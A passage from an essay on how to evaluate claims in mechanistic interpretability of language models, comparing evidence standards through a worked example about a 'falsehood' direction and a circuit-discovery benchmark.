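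The third level is easier to reach in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor cannot both give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same time. The researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed, since backup heads may take over. No single rerun can show that a mechanism is the only one.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles based on the history of neuroscience:

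- Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
- Distinguish whether a part matters from what it does.
- Find out how the parts depend on one another.
- Check what stays the same in other conditions or other networks, and reconsider the choice of unit if necessary.

They add that every one of these steps depends on how researchers take their measurements.

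Two examples from neuroscience show why a single intervention is often not enough. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers its song. The brief silencing also disrupts other regions, so it exaggerates how much the song depends on this one. In mice preparing to move, activity in one hemisphere recovers soon after researchers silence it, but not if they silence both hemispheres at once. This suggests that each hemisphere can restore the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one.

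The principles are good advice about which experiment to do next, but they set no standard for how much evidence is enough, so two teams could follow all five and still disagree. Hu and colleagues also offer no test of whether researchers who follow the principles produce findings that last longer.

### What each measure would ask of one claim

Suppose researchers claim that a direction in a language model represents that a statement is false. The proposals would require different evidence for this claim.

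| Measure | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Known answer | The same method finds the right direction in a network built to store "true" or "false" in a known place |
| Random networks | The direction separates true from false statements better than directions found the same way in random copies |
| Swapping activations | Swapping its value between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" reverses the model's judgment of both |
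| Blind audit | Auditors who can use the direction catch more planted falsehoods, without more false alarms |
| Explanatory virtues | One direction works for geography, history and arithmetic without a list of exceptions, and continues to work on new topics |
| Levels of causal evidence | For a particular statement, changing the direction would have changed the model's judgment; to call it *the* representation, researchers must also rule out others |
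| Five principles | Researchers compare the direction with larger groups of directions, find out what later layers do with it, and look for the same arrangement in other models |

The direction might represent how unlikely a sentence is rather than whether it is true. "Paris is in Italy", for example, is both false and unlikely to be written. A direction for unlikely sentences could easily beat random networks, and if the model uses unlikelihood to judge truth, it could also pass the swapping test. It could even meet the three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for a representation.

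Researchers need to test the two explanations on sentences where their predictions differ. For example, "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false but familiar, and "A banana is a berry" is true but surprising. If the direction marks the lightning sentence as true and the banana sentence as false, unlikelihood is the better explanation. But the model might have learned both mistakes from its training data, so the researchers would have to check its outputs about lightning and bananas in other contexts. They might have to change their claim to "This direction represents that the model treats a statement as false."

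### When the measures disagree

A direction for unlikely sentences could still be useful in an audit, because many planted falsehoods would sound odd. On Laudan's account, it would be progress if it solved an important problem that other methods could not. Someone who measures progress by closeness to truth would say the researchers had misunderstood the model. On Lakatos's account, the claim about falsehood would have failed if it made the wrong prediction about bananas. The disagreement matters in practice, because auditors who trusted the direction would miss any falsehood that sounded familiar.

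Research can also improve understanding without having much practical use. Researchers have explained how small networks add numbers in far more detail than they have explained anything in a commercial model, but those explanations would be little help to an auditor looking for a hidden objective. Pragmatists may reasonably count this as slow progress, although such work can show whether a method recovers real mechanisms.

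In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a method that patches each connection separately and measures the exact effect did well on one test and badly on another. On name completion in GPT-2, its circuits matched the model's behaviour better than those of any other method, with a score of 0.02. On a small network trained to do the same task with a known circuit, it ranked a real connection above a false one only 28% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow, and that testing connections separately can miss what happens when several change together. The two networks are different, so the scores don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a method can find circuits that behave like the model and still be bad at identifying the real connections.

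Researchers who claim progress therefore need to say what has improved. Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers notice flaws in their data, which is progress in solving problems, but the benchmark provides no evidence that they locate a model's variables better than single activations do. Agreement between measures with different weaknesses is more convincing than a high score on any one of them. For the card shuffles, the coset account yielded a new prediction that proved correct, and the later account that explained why the cosets appear also led to compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. Neither result could have come from a flexible probe performing the network's computation itself.
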